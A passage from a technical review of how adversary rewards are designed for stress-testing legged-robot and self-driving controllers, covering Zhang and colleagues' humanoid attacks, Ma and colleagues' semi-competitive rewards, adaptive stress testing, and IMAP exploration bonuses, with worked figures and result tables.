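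However, these falls are only weak evidence for the reversed reward. The adversary decided how strongly to distort each sensor reading, but the gradients of the controller's network determined the direction of the distortion. Two attacks that used gradients alone, with no trained adversary, also caused 4 falls in 10 on flat ground. With so few episodes, 4 in 10 is compatible with a true fall rate between about 12% and 74%.

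*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives the adversary the reversed reward, with added terms that discourage randomness in the attack and in the controller's response. The paper derives a sufficient condition for a successful attack. It assumes that the controller can receive negative rewards, and it counts any drop in the controller's return as a success. When a legged robot can receive negative rewards, a zero-sum adversary may do best by keeping it upright, so an attack could satisfy the condition without causing any falls.

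*Keep on Going*, a later paper by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, tested a reward closer to that of Shi and colleagues on a humanoid, the Unitree G1. It compared a learned adversary with random disturbances within the same limits. Under random disturbances, a controller trained in an undisturbed simulation completed its task 77.3% of the time, and one trained with randomised disturbances 94.4%. Under the learned attack, both had a success rate of 0.0%, with no spread. After adversarial training, the success rate under attack was 95.7%, with a spread of 6.4 points.

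The failure term in this adversary's reward is small. In the extended version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary a bonus with a weight of 1 when the robot falls. If the fall ends the episode, the adversary receives this bonus only once, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth a hundredth of a survival penalty of 1 per step. The tilt and rotation terms are never negative. At their weights of 0.5 and 0.1, they would give the adversary about 0.74 per step for the stumble from the previous section, so two steps of stumbling are worth more than the fall. Based on this reward alone, the adversary should keep the robot staggering, much like the quadruped adversary without a survival penalty.

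The adversary nevertheless defeated both controllers every time. Perhaps a humanoid cannot stagger for long before it falls. The training objective may also have contributed, because it rewards the adversary for lowering the controller's return as well as for raising its own. The walking controller receives up to 3.5 per step from its tracking and survival terms, and a fall stops that reward. But the controller also loses reward for tilting, and beyond about 25 degrees it loses more than 3.5 per step, so this part of the objective would favour a long stagger over a fall if the adversary could sustain one. Zhang and colleagues varied the timing and strength of the attacks and the adversary's penalty for each step it attacks, but they report no test of the other reward terms. Training the same adversary without the fall bonus would show whether the bonus contributes anything.

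## Costs that keep the attack small, rare or realistic

The rewards described so far don't favor a gentle attack over a violent one, except for the penalty per attack mentioned briefly for the humanoid's adversary. The designer limits the size of each push or false reading, but within those limits a stronger attack doesn't itself reduce the adversary's reward. The adversary usually ends up attacking at the maximum allowed strength, often first in one direction and then in the other.

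### Why the adversary pushes at full strength

Over the small range that the limits allow, the effect of a push on the adversary's expected return is often close to a straight line:

$$Q(s, d) \approx Q_0(s) + q(s)\,d, \qquad |d| \le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is the push in newtons and $q(s)$ is how much each newton adds to the return in state $s$. The return is linear in $d$, so the best push is $+d_{\max}$ when $q(s)$ is positive and $-d_{\max}$ when it is negative.

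Suppose each newton to the left adds 0.01. A push of 50 newtons then adds 0.5, and a push of 100 newtons, the limit in the simple quadruped experiments, adds 1.0. The adversary would still use all 100 newtons if each one added only 0.0001. Once the robot's body swings back, a push to the left steadies it, so $q$ changes sign and the best push becomes 100 newtons to the right. Control engineers call this switching between limits "bang-bang" control.

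A penalty that grows with the square of the push would change the answer. If each newton adds $q$ and the penalty for a push of $d$ newtons is $c\,d^2$, the adversary's best push is $q/(2c)$, up to the limit. With $c = 0.0001$, it pushes with 50 newtons when each newton adds 0.01 and with 10 newtons when each adds 0.002.

Shi and colleagues trained an adversary without a smoothness penalty and saw the bang-bang pattern, in which the attack keeps jumping between positive and negative. The error of the real orientation estimator they measured does not do this. Such an attack can make the robot fall, but the designer mostly learns about a sensor fault that the robot is unlikely to have.

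Limiting the rate of change helps only partly. In the attacks on the contest-tested controller, the rate limit made a swing from +3 to −3 degrees take at least 0.4 seconds, but the adversary could still spend most of its time at either extreme.

Full-strength attacks also cause problems when used to train a better controller. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, report three with the zero-sum reward. Some controllers became too cautious to drive well. Some failed so much early in training that they never recovered. Others adapted to constant maximum disturbances and performed poorly under any other kind.

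### Paying for disturbances below the limit

Ma and colleagues kept the reversed reward and added a payment for holding back. Their controller drives a simulated car along a straight three-lane road with no other traffic. The car starts in the middle lane at 10 m/s and has up to 10 seconds, or 200 steps, to reach and hold a randomly chosen lane. The adversary can alter the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² and the steering by up to 4 degrees, which is a fifth of what the controller itself can command. Its reward is

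$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = -r^{\text{ctrl}}_t + 3\,[\,|\delta_{\text{acc}}| < \delta_{\text{acc}}^{\max}\,] + 3\,[\,|\delta_{\text{steer}}| < \delta_{\text{steer}}^{\max}\,]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues call this game semi-competitive, because the adversary opposes the controller but also earns something by going easy on it.

The bonus for mild disturbances was expected to adapt the attack to the controller's skill. Early in training, the controller drives badly under any disturbance, so the adversary loses little by staying mild. As the controller improves, mild disturbances achieve less, and the adversary has more reason to give up the bonus and use a stronger disturbance.

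The bonus is all or nothing, so a disturbance at 99% of the limit gets the same 3 as no disturbance. The bonus restrains the adversary only because the adversary's actions are drawn at random from a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10% of the limit, an adversary whose average disturbance equals the limit stays below it half the time and gets 1.5 on average, while one that averages 80% of the limit gets 2.93. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 1% of the limit, the adversary can average 97% of the limit and get almost the full 3. A penalty based on the squared disturbance would not have this weakness.

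The payments also change whether the adversary gains from a crash. The controller earns at most 3.5 per step: 3 for being within 5 cm of the lane's centre and 0.5 for speed. If the car leaves the road, the controller receives −5 and the episode ends. The adversary's rewards are then:

| | Reversed reward only | With both payments |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible driving, mild disturbances | −3.5 per step | +2.5 per step |
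| Best possible driving, both disturbances at the limit | −3.5 per step | −3.5 per step |
| Car leaves the road, mild disturbances | +5 once | +11 once |

Under the reversed reward alone, a crash stops the adversary's losses. Once bonuses for mild steps are added, the adversary earns at least 2.5 for each such step, however well the car drives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, five more steps on the road bring at least 12.3, more than the 11 for a crash. The adversary therefore does best to keep the car on the road until the last few steps.

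Ma and colleagues wanted an adversary that causes failures with the smallest possible disturbance, but their reward does not favour failures. It adds 3 for each disturbance below its limit, and a crash shortens the episode, so an adversary that causes one loses the rewards it would have collected in the remaining steps. Subtracting 3 for each disturbance at its limit instead would remove the problem. The two versions differ by a constant 6 per step, which would not matter if every episode had the same length.

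The mild adversary may have been an advantage for training a controller. Ma and colleagues trained five controllers, one of them by ordinary reinforcement learning without disturbances. Each of the other four used a different combination of adversary reward (with or without the extra reward terms) and training method (RARL or neural fictitious self-play, NFSP). In NFSP, each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the opponent's latest version.

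They then ran each controller for 500 episodes per test. Under random disturbances with many extreme values, the controllers trained with the payments did better than those trained with the zero-sum reward. The NFSP controller with the payments never crashed and kept the highest reward when the disturbances were strongest. The ordinary controller rarely crashed, but its reward fell quickly as the disturbances grew.

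In a second test, a new adversary trained against each frozen controller. The NFSP controller with the payments again had no crashes, and its reward stayed at about 400 per episode. The ordinary controller began with a high reward and no crashes, then quickly got worse as the adversary learned.

Two more tests changed the car. In one, the steering could turn by at most 4.5 degrees per step, which imitates the slower response of a real test vehicle. In the other, the distance from the car's centre of mass to each axle varied between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. Many of the adversarially trained controllers did no better than the ordinary one in these tests, and some were less safe. Only NFSP with the payments made the car safer, though its reward was slightly lower.

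Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helped only when it used both the added reward terms and NFSP. Over all the tests, the other three combinations performed poorly in both safety and driving. The evidence is thin, because they report a single trained controller for each combination and chose the value of 3 for the added reward terms after trying several. The tests also measured how well the controllers learned to drive, so they do not show that the added terms help an adversary find crashes.

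Another way to match the attack to the controller is to leave the adversary's reward alone and adjust its strength during training. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, execute a mixture of the two sides' actions:

$$a = (1-\epsilon)\,a_{\text{ctrl}} + \epsilon\,a_{\text{adv}}$$

A preliminary experiment compared fixed values of $\epsilon$. At 0.2, the controllers scored clearly worse in their normal environment on tasks such as Hopper and HalfCheetah, but most kept more of their performance when the experimenters changed the body's mass. At 0.01, performance in the normal environment was about the same as without an adversary. The proposed method therefore adjusts $\epsilon$ during training, raising it when the adversary's action is closer to the controller's than the recent average and lowering it when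 the action is further away. The designer then doesn't have to choose one strength for the whole of training. This is less useful for testing a frozen controller, because the tester usually wants to know what happens at one stated strength.

### Charging for every attacked step

The humanoid study by Zhang and colleagues restrains the number of attacked steps instead of the size of the disturbance. At each step, the adversary chooses its disturbances and also a switch $b$, which is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it does not. Its reward is

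$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = [\text{fall}] + 0.5\,(\theta_r^2+\theta_p^2) + 0.1\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + 0.5\,v_z^2 - 0.1\,b_t$$

where $\theta_r$ and $\theta_p$ are the body's roll and pitch angles, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ its roll and pitch rates, and $v_z$ its vertical speed.

This report has cited one study under two titles. Zhang and colleagues posted it in July 2025 as *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. By November 2025 they had retitled it *Keep on Going*, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They also renamed the attack, from "critical" in the first version to "selective" in the later ones.

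Zhang and colleagues first limited the adversary to attacking on at most $N$ steps per episode. Reinforcement learning does not handle such a limit easily, so they replaced it with a penalty $\lambda$ for each attacked step, set here to 0.1. A higher penalty corresponds to a smaller $N$.

An adversary with a budget of 20 attacked steps can use all 20 even if they gain it very little. An adversary penalized for each attacked step attacks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalized adversary fails to topple the robot, the robot may be robust, or toppling it may have taken so many attacked steps that the total penalty would have exceeded the reward. A tester can distinguish these cases by retraining the adversary with a lower penalty.

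What the adversary should do at a given price follows from the other terms. For the stumble in the earlier examples, the tilt and rotation terms come to about 0.74 per step. During steady walking, the same terms come to only about 0.03, so an attack that changes nothing loses money. Suppose ten attacked steps cause a stumble that lasts one second, or 50 steps. Ignoring discounting and the adversary's separate incentive to lower the controller's return, the stumble is worth 37, and the effect of the charge is:

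| Charge per attacked step | Cost of the ten attacks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | −63 |

With a penalty of 0.001 per attacked step, the adversary has almost no reason to stop attacking between stumbles, since 1,000 attacked steps reduce its reward by only 1. With a penalty of 10, it does best not to attack at all. With a penalty of 0.1, it still gains from attacks that work but loses too much reward if it attacks constantly without success.

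Zhang and colleagues tested attack penalties from 0.001 to 10 on a controller that imitates whole-body human movements. As the penalty rose, the adversary attacked in a smaller share of steps. The controller trained against the adversary performed better as the penalty rose to about 0.1, then worse at higher values. The best penalty for finding falls may be different, because they did not report how often the robot fell at each value.

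The adversary that defeated both humanoid controllers every time was already subject to this penalty and made only small changes. It altered each joint reading by at most 0.015 radians (about 0.9 degrees), each motor torque by at most 5%, and the measured height of the ground by at most 20% plus 2.5 cm. Random disturbances of the same size did far less damage, so the timing and direction of the attack mattered more than its size.

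The timing of the attacks also looks sensible. The adversary attacked more often on difficult tasks than on easy ones. When the robot walked from flat ground towards stairs, the adversary did not attack until the robot was about to step up, then attacked a few times and made it fall.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an adversary that attacks at every step. They describe it as the stronger attacker, so penalizing attacks makes the selective adversary somewhat weaker. But the controllers trained against the constant attacker became too cautious. They lost more reward than the controllers trained against the selective adversary when disturbances reached up to four times the usual limits, and they performed worse even with no disturbance. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that constant attacks change every state the controller sees, so it learns to move defensively everywhere instead of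 correcting its weak points.

On a real Unitree G1, the controller trained against the selective adversary crossed difficult ground more reliably than the one trained with random disturbances. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 50 trials:

| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 54% | 47% | 71% | 73% | 82% |
| Selective adversary | 90% | 84% | 93% | 90% | 95% |

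The average rises from 65% to 90%, or 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call this a 40% improvement, which is roughly the relative gain. In a second real-world test, the robot had to follow a 120-second dance. It lost its balance after 65 seconds under the controller trained with random disturbances. Under the controller trained against the adversary, it finished the dance with 32% less tracking error.

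These tests support adversarial training, but they do not show how much the attack penalty contributed, because the controller trained against constant attacks was not tested on the robot. Some simulation results also changed between versions of the paper. On undisturbed ground, the adversarially trained controller's average speed error was 0.195 m/s in the earlier version and 0.19 m/s in the published one, while the error of the controller trained with random disturbances rose from 0.206 to 0.25 m/s. That rise accounts for almost all of the increase in the adversarially trained controller's advantage, from about 5% to 24%.

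### Bounding how sharply the attack can change

A rare attack can still be abrupt. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised the adversary's network for being able to react sharply to small changes in what it observes. They subtract the penalty from the training objective, not from the reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{adv}}_t\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

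Here $\theta^i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, and $\|\theta^i\|_\infty$ is its largest row sum of absolute weights. The product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

To see why, follow a small change through the network.

1. Every observation changes by at most 0.01.
2. If the largest row sum in the first layer is 4, no neuron's input in that layer changes by more than 0.04.
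3. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot enlarge the change.
4. With largest row sums of 3 and 2 in the next two layers, the output changes by at most $0.01 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.24$.

If training halves all three row sums, the limit falls from 0.24 to 0.03. The adversary can then still reverse its attack, but only if the robot's state changes enough. The actual change is usually much smaller than the limit, because reaching the limit would require the rows with the largest sums in every layer to align.

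The Lipschitz penalty doesn't limit the size of an attack. A network that outputs the maximum force in every state has a Lipschitz constant of zero, because its output never changes. The designer therefore still needs size limits, and Shi and colleagues used them alongside the penalty. The penalty also doesn't smooth the random variation that PPO adds to the adversary's actions during training, because it applies only to the network's output. A tester can avoid that variation by having the trained adversary always take its average action.

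Because the penalty is outside the reward, it does not reduce the adversary's reward at each step. It therefore does not affect whether a quick fall or a long stagger gives more reward, as a penalty inside the reward can. In principle, it could still prevent a fall that needs quick reversals.

Shi and colleagues trained one adversary with the smoothness penalty and one without, and both caused falls in simulation. The attack without the penalty jumped between its limits, whereas the attack with it changed gradually, more like the measured estimator error. They do not compare fall rates or attack times, so this result would not show whether the penalty moderately weakened the attack. They also used the penalty in the real-robot test but did not test an adversary without it there, so it is unclear how much the smoothness helped. Zhang and colleagues added the same penalty to their humanoid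 adversary, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

### Charging for improbable disturbances

A disturbance that is small, smooth or rarely applied can still be very unlikely to occur. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by searching for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. Its developers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour.

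The car follows a rule-based driving model that brakes for the closest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. The adversary controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise the car's sensors add to their measured positions and speeds. Its reward is

$$r^{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{distance} & \text{if time runs out without a collision} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

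The distance is the gap between the car and the nearest pedestrian when time runs out. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the adversary's action is. When the parts of the action vary independently, as they do here,

$$M = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected value of part $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. Koren and colleagues assume that a pedestrian on average keeps walking in a straight line at constant speed, and that the sensors on average have no error. An action two standard deviations from this expectation costs $\log 3 = 1.10$.

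The adversary never does better by giving up a collision to keep its actions probable, because the penalty for missing the pedestrian is much larger than the penalty for improbable actions. Taking an action ten standard deviations from normal at each of 100 steps would add a penalty of only 240, while missing the pedestrian adds at least 10,000. Discounted at 0.99 to the start of the episode, the penalty for a miss is still about 3,700. The probability term therefore only determines which collision the adversary looks for. In the humanoid study, by contrast, a large enough penalty on the attack could stop it altogether.

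The distance term helps the adversary learn before its first collision. Ending an episode 5 metres from the car instead of 10 increases the reward by 5,000, so early attempts can improve even if all of them miss. Since the term applies only to misses, it cannot make a near miss more rewarding than a collision.

Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, as ways of maximising this reward. Scores closer to zero mean a more probable collision, as measured by the reward.

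| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios, and reinforcement learning found more probable ones. The difference in the number of steps they needed is smaller than the reported figures suggest, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average length of a tree-search run by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single tree-search run took about 4.9 million steps to find a collision in the first scenario and 16 million in the third, still more than reinforcement learning needed, but only about 18,500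 in the second.

The logarithm makes the reward a poor stand-in for probability in some cases. Under the bell curves that Koren and colleagues assume, the logarithm of an action's probability falls by $M^2/2$, not by $\log(1+M)$. Compare one violent action with ten slightly unusual ones:

| Attack | Cost in the reward, $\log(1+M)$ | Cost under the bell curve, $M^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One step with $M = 10$ | 2.4 | 50 |
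| Ten steps with $M = 1$ | 6.9 | 5 |

The reward ranks the single violent action as more likely, although the action is far less likely under the assumed model. An adversary with this reward may therefore settle on a short, extreme disturbance to which the model assigns a very low probability.

The same feature probably accounts for part of tree search's low scores. Its solutions contained a little sensor noise at every step, and the small penalties added up. With the noise set to zero, its score in the first scenario improves from −131 to −71, close to reinforcement learning's −62. Under $M^2/2$, the penalty for very small noise would have been almost zero.

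*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a later version of the crosswalk reward. It makes the penalties for a miss ten times larger and penalises $M$ itself instead of its logarithm. The two attacks in the table above would both get a penalty of 10, so the violent one would no longer get a higher reward, but the penalty still doesn't follow the bell curve. A tester who trusts the probability model could use $M^2/2$ as the penalty.

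Whatever form the penalty takes, it can only make the attack as realistic as the model it is based on. Koren and colleagues note that a real pedestrian's behaviour depends on factors their model leaves out, such as where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

### Failures that are the car's fault

A probable collision does not necessarily reveal a fault in the controller. In the first and third of Koren and colleagues' scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian and say that such a collision gives the car's designer nothing to improve. In the second scenario, the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual and walked straight on. The car hit the pedestrian because it did not react to anyone still on the kerb. The designer can fix this by making the car account for people beyond the edge of the road.

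As a remedy, Koren and colleagues suggest changing the failure term to count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal rule for assigning blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) takes such a rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving, and adds a term based on it to the reward. A second new term rewards sequences of events that differ from one another, so that the search does not keep returning the same failure.

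The paper tests the second term, the one for variety, on a single-lane road with two cars and two pedestrians, where a failure means a car comes too close to a pedestrian or to the other car. With the ordinary reward, the search found only one type of failure, in which the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. With the variety term, the search also found cases where the first car braked too little for a pedestrian on the crossing or the second car followed the first too closely. Both new types are faults in how a car drives, which a designer could fix, and the search found them even though the variety term does not measure blame.

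## Bonuses for exploring the controller's states

A reward for varied failures helps only if the adversary finds failures at all. With a sparse failure signal, it may never find one, because PPO explores by adding random noise to the adversary's actions, and most of that noise cancels out over time. Suppose the noise on a sideways push has a standard deviation of 30 newtons, and the adversary picks a new push fifty times a second. Averaged over one second, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 4 newtons. If toppling the robot takes an average of 50 newtons for a full second, noise alone will not topple it, because 50 newtons is almost 12 standard deviations away.

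Noise also does little to help an adversary that has already found a mediocre attack, because PPO keeps raising the probability of whatever worked. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, saw a related effect in a language model learning to attack another. When the model was rewarded only for success, its attacks became less diverse while their success rate kept rising.

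Hand-designed reward terms for tilt or torque can guide the adversary to a first fall, but the designer has to know what comes before a failure. An exploration bonus rewards the adversary for bringing the controller into unfamiliar states, some of which the controller may handle badly, so the designer doesn't need this knowledge.

### Adding a bonus to the attack objective

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, which Zheng and colleagues first posted in 2023, introduced a method called Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP). The adversary either falsifies the controller's observations or plays against it in a game. Its objective is

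$$J(\pi) = J_{\text{attack}}(\pi) + \tau_k\, J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi)$$

$J_{\text{attack}}$ is the negative of a simple success score for the controller, such as 1 if it runs far enough and 0 otherwise. The weight $\tau_k$ can change with each training iteration $k$.

The bonus depends on $d(s)$, the share of time the attacked controller spends in state $s$. PPO needs a reward at each step, so IMAP uses the derivative of the bonus with respect to $d(s)$, which is the rate at which the bonus grows as the controller spends more time in $s$. The adversary keeps separate value estimates for the attack reward and the bonus.

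### Four ways to define the bonus

**State coverage** rewards the adversary for spreading the controller's time over many states. The measure is entropy:

$$J_{\text{bonus}} = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$$

Suppose a robot can be upright, leaning left, leaning right or crouching. If it spends 97% of its time upright and 1% in each of the other states, the entropy is 0.17. If it spends 25% in each, the entropy is 1.39. The reward per step is $-\ln d(s) - 1$, where $d(s)$ is the fraction of time spent in state $s$. This reward is 3.6 for a state that takes up 1% of the time and −0.97 for one that takes up 97%.

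Real states are lists of continuous numbers, so a state almost never repeats exactly. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate $d(s)$ as 1 divided by the distance from $s$ to its $K$-th nearest neighbour among the states in the latest batch of experience. A state ten times as far from its $K$-th nearest neighbour as another state gets $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ more reward.

**Policy coverage** uses the same entropy formula but replaces $d$ with $\rho = \sum_i d_i$, the sum over all past versions of the adversary. The estimate uses neighbours from a buffer of every state visited since training began. If the adversary made the robot lean left for its first fifty iterations and now only makes it lean right, state coverage would reward going back to the left, but policy coverage would not, because the buffer already contains many such states.

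**Risk** rewards the adversary for bringing the controller close to a chosen state $s^*$:

$$J_{\text{bonus}} = -\sum_s d(s)\,\lVert s - s^*\rVert$$

This bonus needs no density estimate, because the reward at each step is the negative distance to $s^*$, which defaults to the state in which the episode began. If a robot that has to run past a distant line is still close to that state, it has usually made little progress. Although the paper groups this bonus with the exploration bonuses, it takes no account of where the adversary has already been, so it works more like a hand-designed guidance term.

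**Divergence** rewards the adversary for acting differently from its own past versions. A second network, the mimic, learns to imitate those versions. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the adversary's action probabilities differ from the mimic's. If both draw an action from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 when their means differ by 0.1, and 2 when they differ by 0.2. The bonus doesn't depend on how the controller responds, so an adversary could earn it with new attacks that all have the same effect.

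### When the bonus distracts the adversary

Late in training, the adversary may earn more reward by exploring than by attacking. Zheng and colleagues call this "distraction" and found it mainly in tasks with sparse rewards. State-coverage bonuses are especially prone to it because they do not shrink as training continues. Even after a thousand iterations, an adversary that keeps the controller visiting many states still earns the full entropy bonus.

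The attack must therefore remain optimal without the bonus. IMAP approximates this condition by requiring that no update makes the attack worse:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{attack}}(\pi) + J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{attack}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{attack}}(\pi_k)$$

A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. Dividing the result by $1+\lambda$ leaves the attack objective with a weight of 1 and the bonus with a weight of

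$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,\big(J_{\text{attack}}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{\text{attack}}(\pi_k)\big)$$

Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, so the bonus has its full weight. If the attack becomes less effective, $\lambda$ rises and the bonus shrinks. The step size $\eta$ determines how much $\lambda$ changes.

According to Zheng and colleagues, $\lambda$ grows as training progresses, so the adversary moves from exploring to attacking. The update rule doesn't guarantee this. The successive changes add up, and since $\lambda$ cannot go below zero, it always equals $\eta$ times the gap between the best attack so far and the current one. For an adversary whose best success rate was 60% and whose current rate is 50%:

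| $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Weight of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.17 |

Once the adversary is back at 60%, the weight returns to 1 in every row. An adversary that improves steadily would therefore keep the full bonus to the end. In practice, measured success rates fluctuate, which keeps $\lambda$ above zero, and a larger $\eta$ raises it further. This may be why larger values of $\eta$ worked better in tests of 1, 5, 10 and 50, although the differences were small.

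The rule also can't detect when the bonus distracts the adversary from the start. If the bonus keeps the adversary from ever causing a failure, the attack's performance never drops, so the weight stays at 1.

If a tester counts only falls as successful attacks, any bonus that is positive at each step gives the adversary a reason to keep the robot upright. With a one-off reward of 1 for a fall and $\gamma = 0.99$, a lasting bonus of just over 0.01 per step outweighs the fall reward. In IMAP's running and navigation tasks, by contrast, a long episode doesn't count against the adversary, because a robot that wanders until time runs out has failed.

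### Four tasks with dense rewards

In their first experiments, Zheng and colleagues attacked the observations of controllers for Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant, tasks that give reward at nearly every step. The 22 controllers included ordinary ones and others trained with five defences. The baseline was SA-RL, the learned attack on sensor readings described earlier, but trained with the same simple success signal as IMAP instead of the controller's training reward.

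That change of reward may matter as much as the bonuses. An ordinary Hopper controller had a return of 636 under the original SA-RL and only 80 under the version with the success signal. For Ant, the original gave the lower return, −872 compared with 351. These results would be expected if the success signal leads to falls and the full reward leads to running backwards, although the two papers may also have trained their adversaries differently.

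The best of the four IMAP attacks beat SA-RL on 15 of the 22 controllers, but this comparison favours IMAP because it had four attempts and SA-RL had one. Policy coverage alone beat SA-RL on 13 controllers, tied on two and lost on seven, several of them by tiny margins. The controllers' average return on each task was about 12% lower under policy coverage than under SA-RL for Hopper and Walker, and less than 2% lower for HalfCheetah and Ant.

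The strongest defence in the comparison was WocaR, which trains a controller to raise an estimate of its worst-case return. IMAP cut the returns of these controllers by 34% to 54%:

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Best IMAP attack | Loss under SA-RL | Loss under IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 | 1,646 (policy coverage) | 49% | 54% |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,871 | 2,740 (risk) | 31% | 34% |
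| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 (state coverage) | 29% | 38% |

Most of the damage was therefore possible without any exploration bonus. The advantage on Walker is small compared with the variation between episodes, which had a standard deviation above 1,000. In the paper's example, however, the attacks had visibly different effects on the WocaR Walker, which had learned to keep its body low. SA-RL neither slowed nor toppled it, while IMAP made it lean forward and fall.

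### Nine tasks with sparse rewards

The bonuses made more difference when the controller's reward was sparse. In the following table, a score close to 1 means the controller still completed its task, so lower scores are better for the adversary. Without an attack, every controller scored between 0.91 and 0.99. The last column gives the score for the best of the four bonuses when combined with the adaptive weight.

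| Task | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best with adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 (policy coverage) |
| Walker | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 (risk) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 (state coverage) |
| Ant | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 (divergence) |
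| Humanoid, standing up | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 (policy coverage) |
| Humanoid, running | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.35 (policy coverage) |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 (policy coverage) |
| Ant in four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 (risk) |
| Robot arm reaching a point | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 (policy coverage) |

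The clearest gain was on Walker. SA-RL barely affected the controller in 5 million steps of training, but training with the risk bonus produced a nearly perfect attack in 0.5 million. On the humanoid that has to stand up, SA-RL took all 5 million steps to lower the score to 0.88, while policy coverage lowered it to 0.4 within 2.5 million.

Policy coverage had the best average of the four bonuses, though none was best everywhere. Zheng and colleagues recommend trying it first and then the others. They advise against combining bonuses because they may conflict. Trying all four with and without the adaptive weight takes eight times as many training steps as a single run, so a tester who doesn't know in advance which bonus will work loses part of the gain in speed.

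The risk bonus had the least consistent results. It gave the best fixed-weight attack on Hopper, Walker and the running humanoid, but had almost no effect on three other tasks. Zheng and colleagues note that Hopper and Walker are unstable and fall easily. The sign of the bonus may matter too. The bonus is the negative of a distance, so it is never positive and works like a penalty at every step until a fall ends the episode. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and the standing-up task, falls don't end the episode, and the risk bonus had almost no effect. This explanation is a guess, but logging the bonus in episodes with and without a fall would test it.

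The ablation of the adaptive weight gave mixed results. The best adaptive attack was stronger than the best fixed-weight attack on four tasks, equal on one and weaker on four. Three of the four gains were only 0.02, and the gains on Ant and in the four rooms could be chance even over 1,000 episodes. Averaged over all nine tasks, the controller scored 0.11 under the best fixed-weight attacks and 0.21 under the best adaptive ones.

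Almost all of that gap comes from Walker, where the best adaptive attack left the controller at 0.80. This is close to SA-RL's 0.85, so the adaptive weight may have mostly switched the bonus off. The adaptive weight helped a lot where a bonus had badly distracted the adversary. With the risk bonus in the four rooms, it lowered the controller's score from 0.74 to 0.22. It therefore seems best suited to correcting a bonus that distracts the adversary, and a tester should keep the fixed-weight run for comparison.

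### Two competitive games

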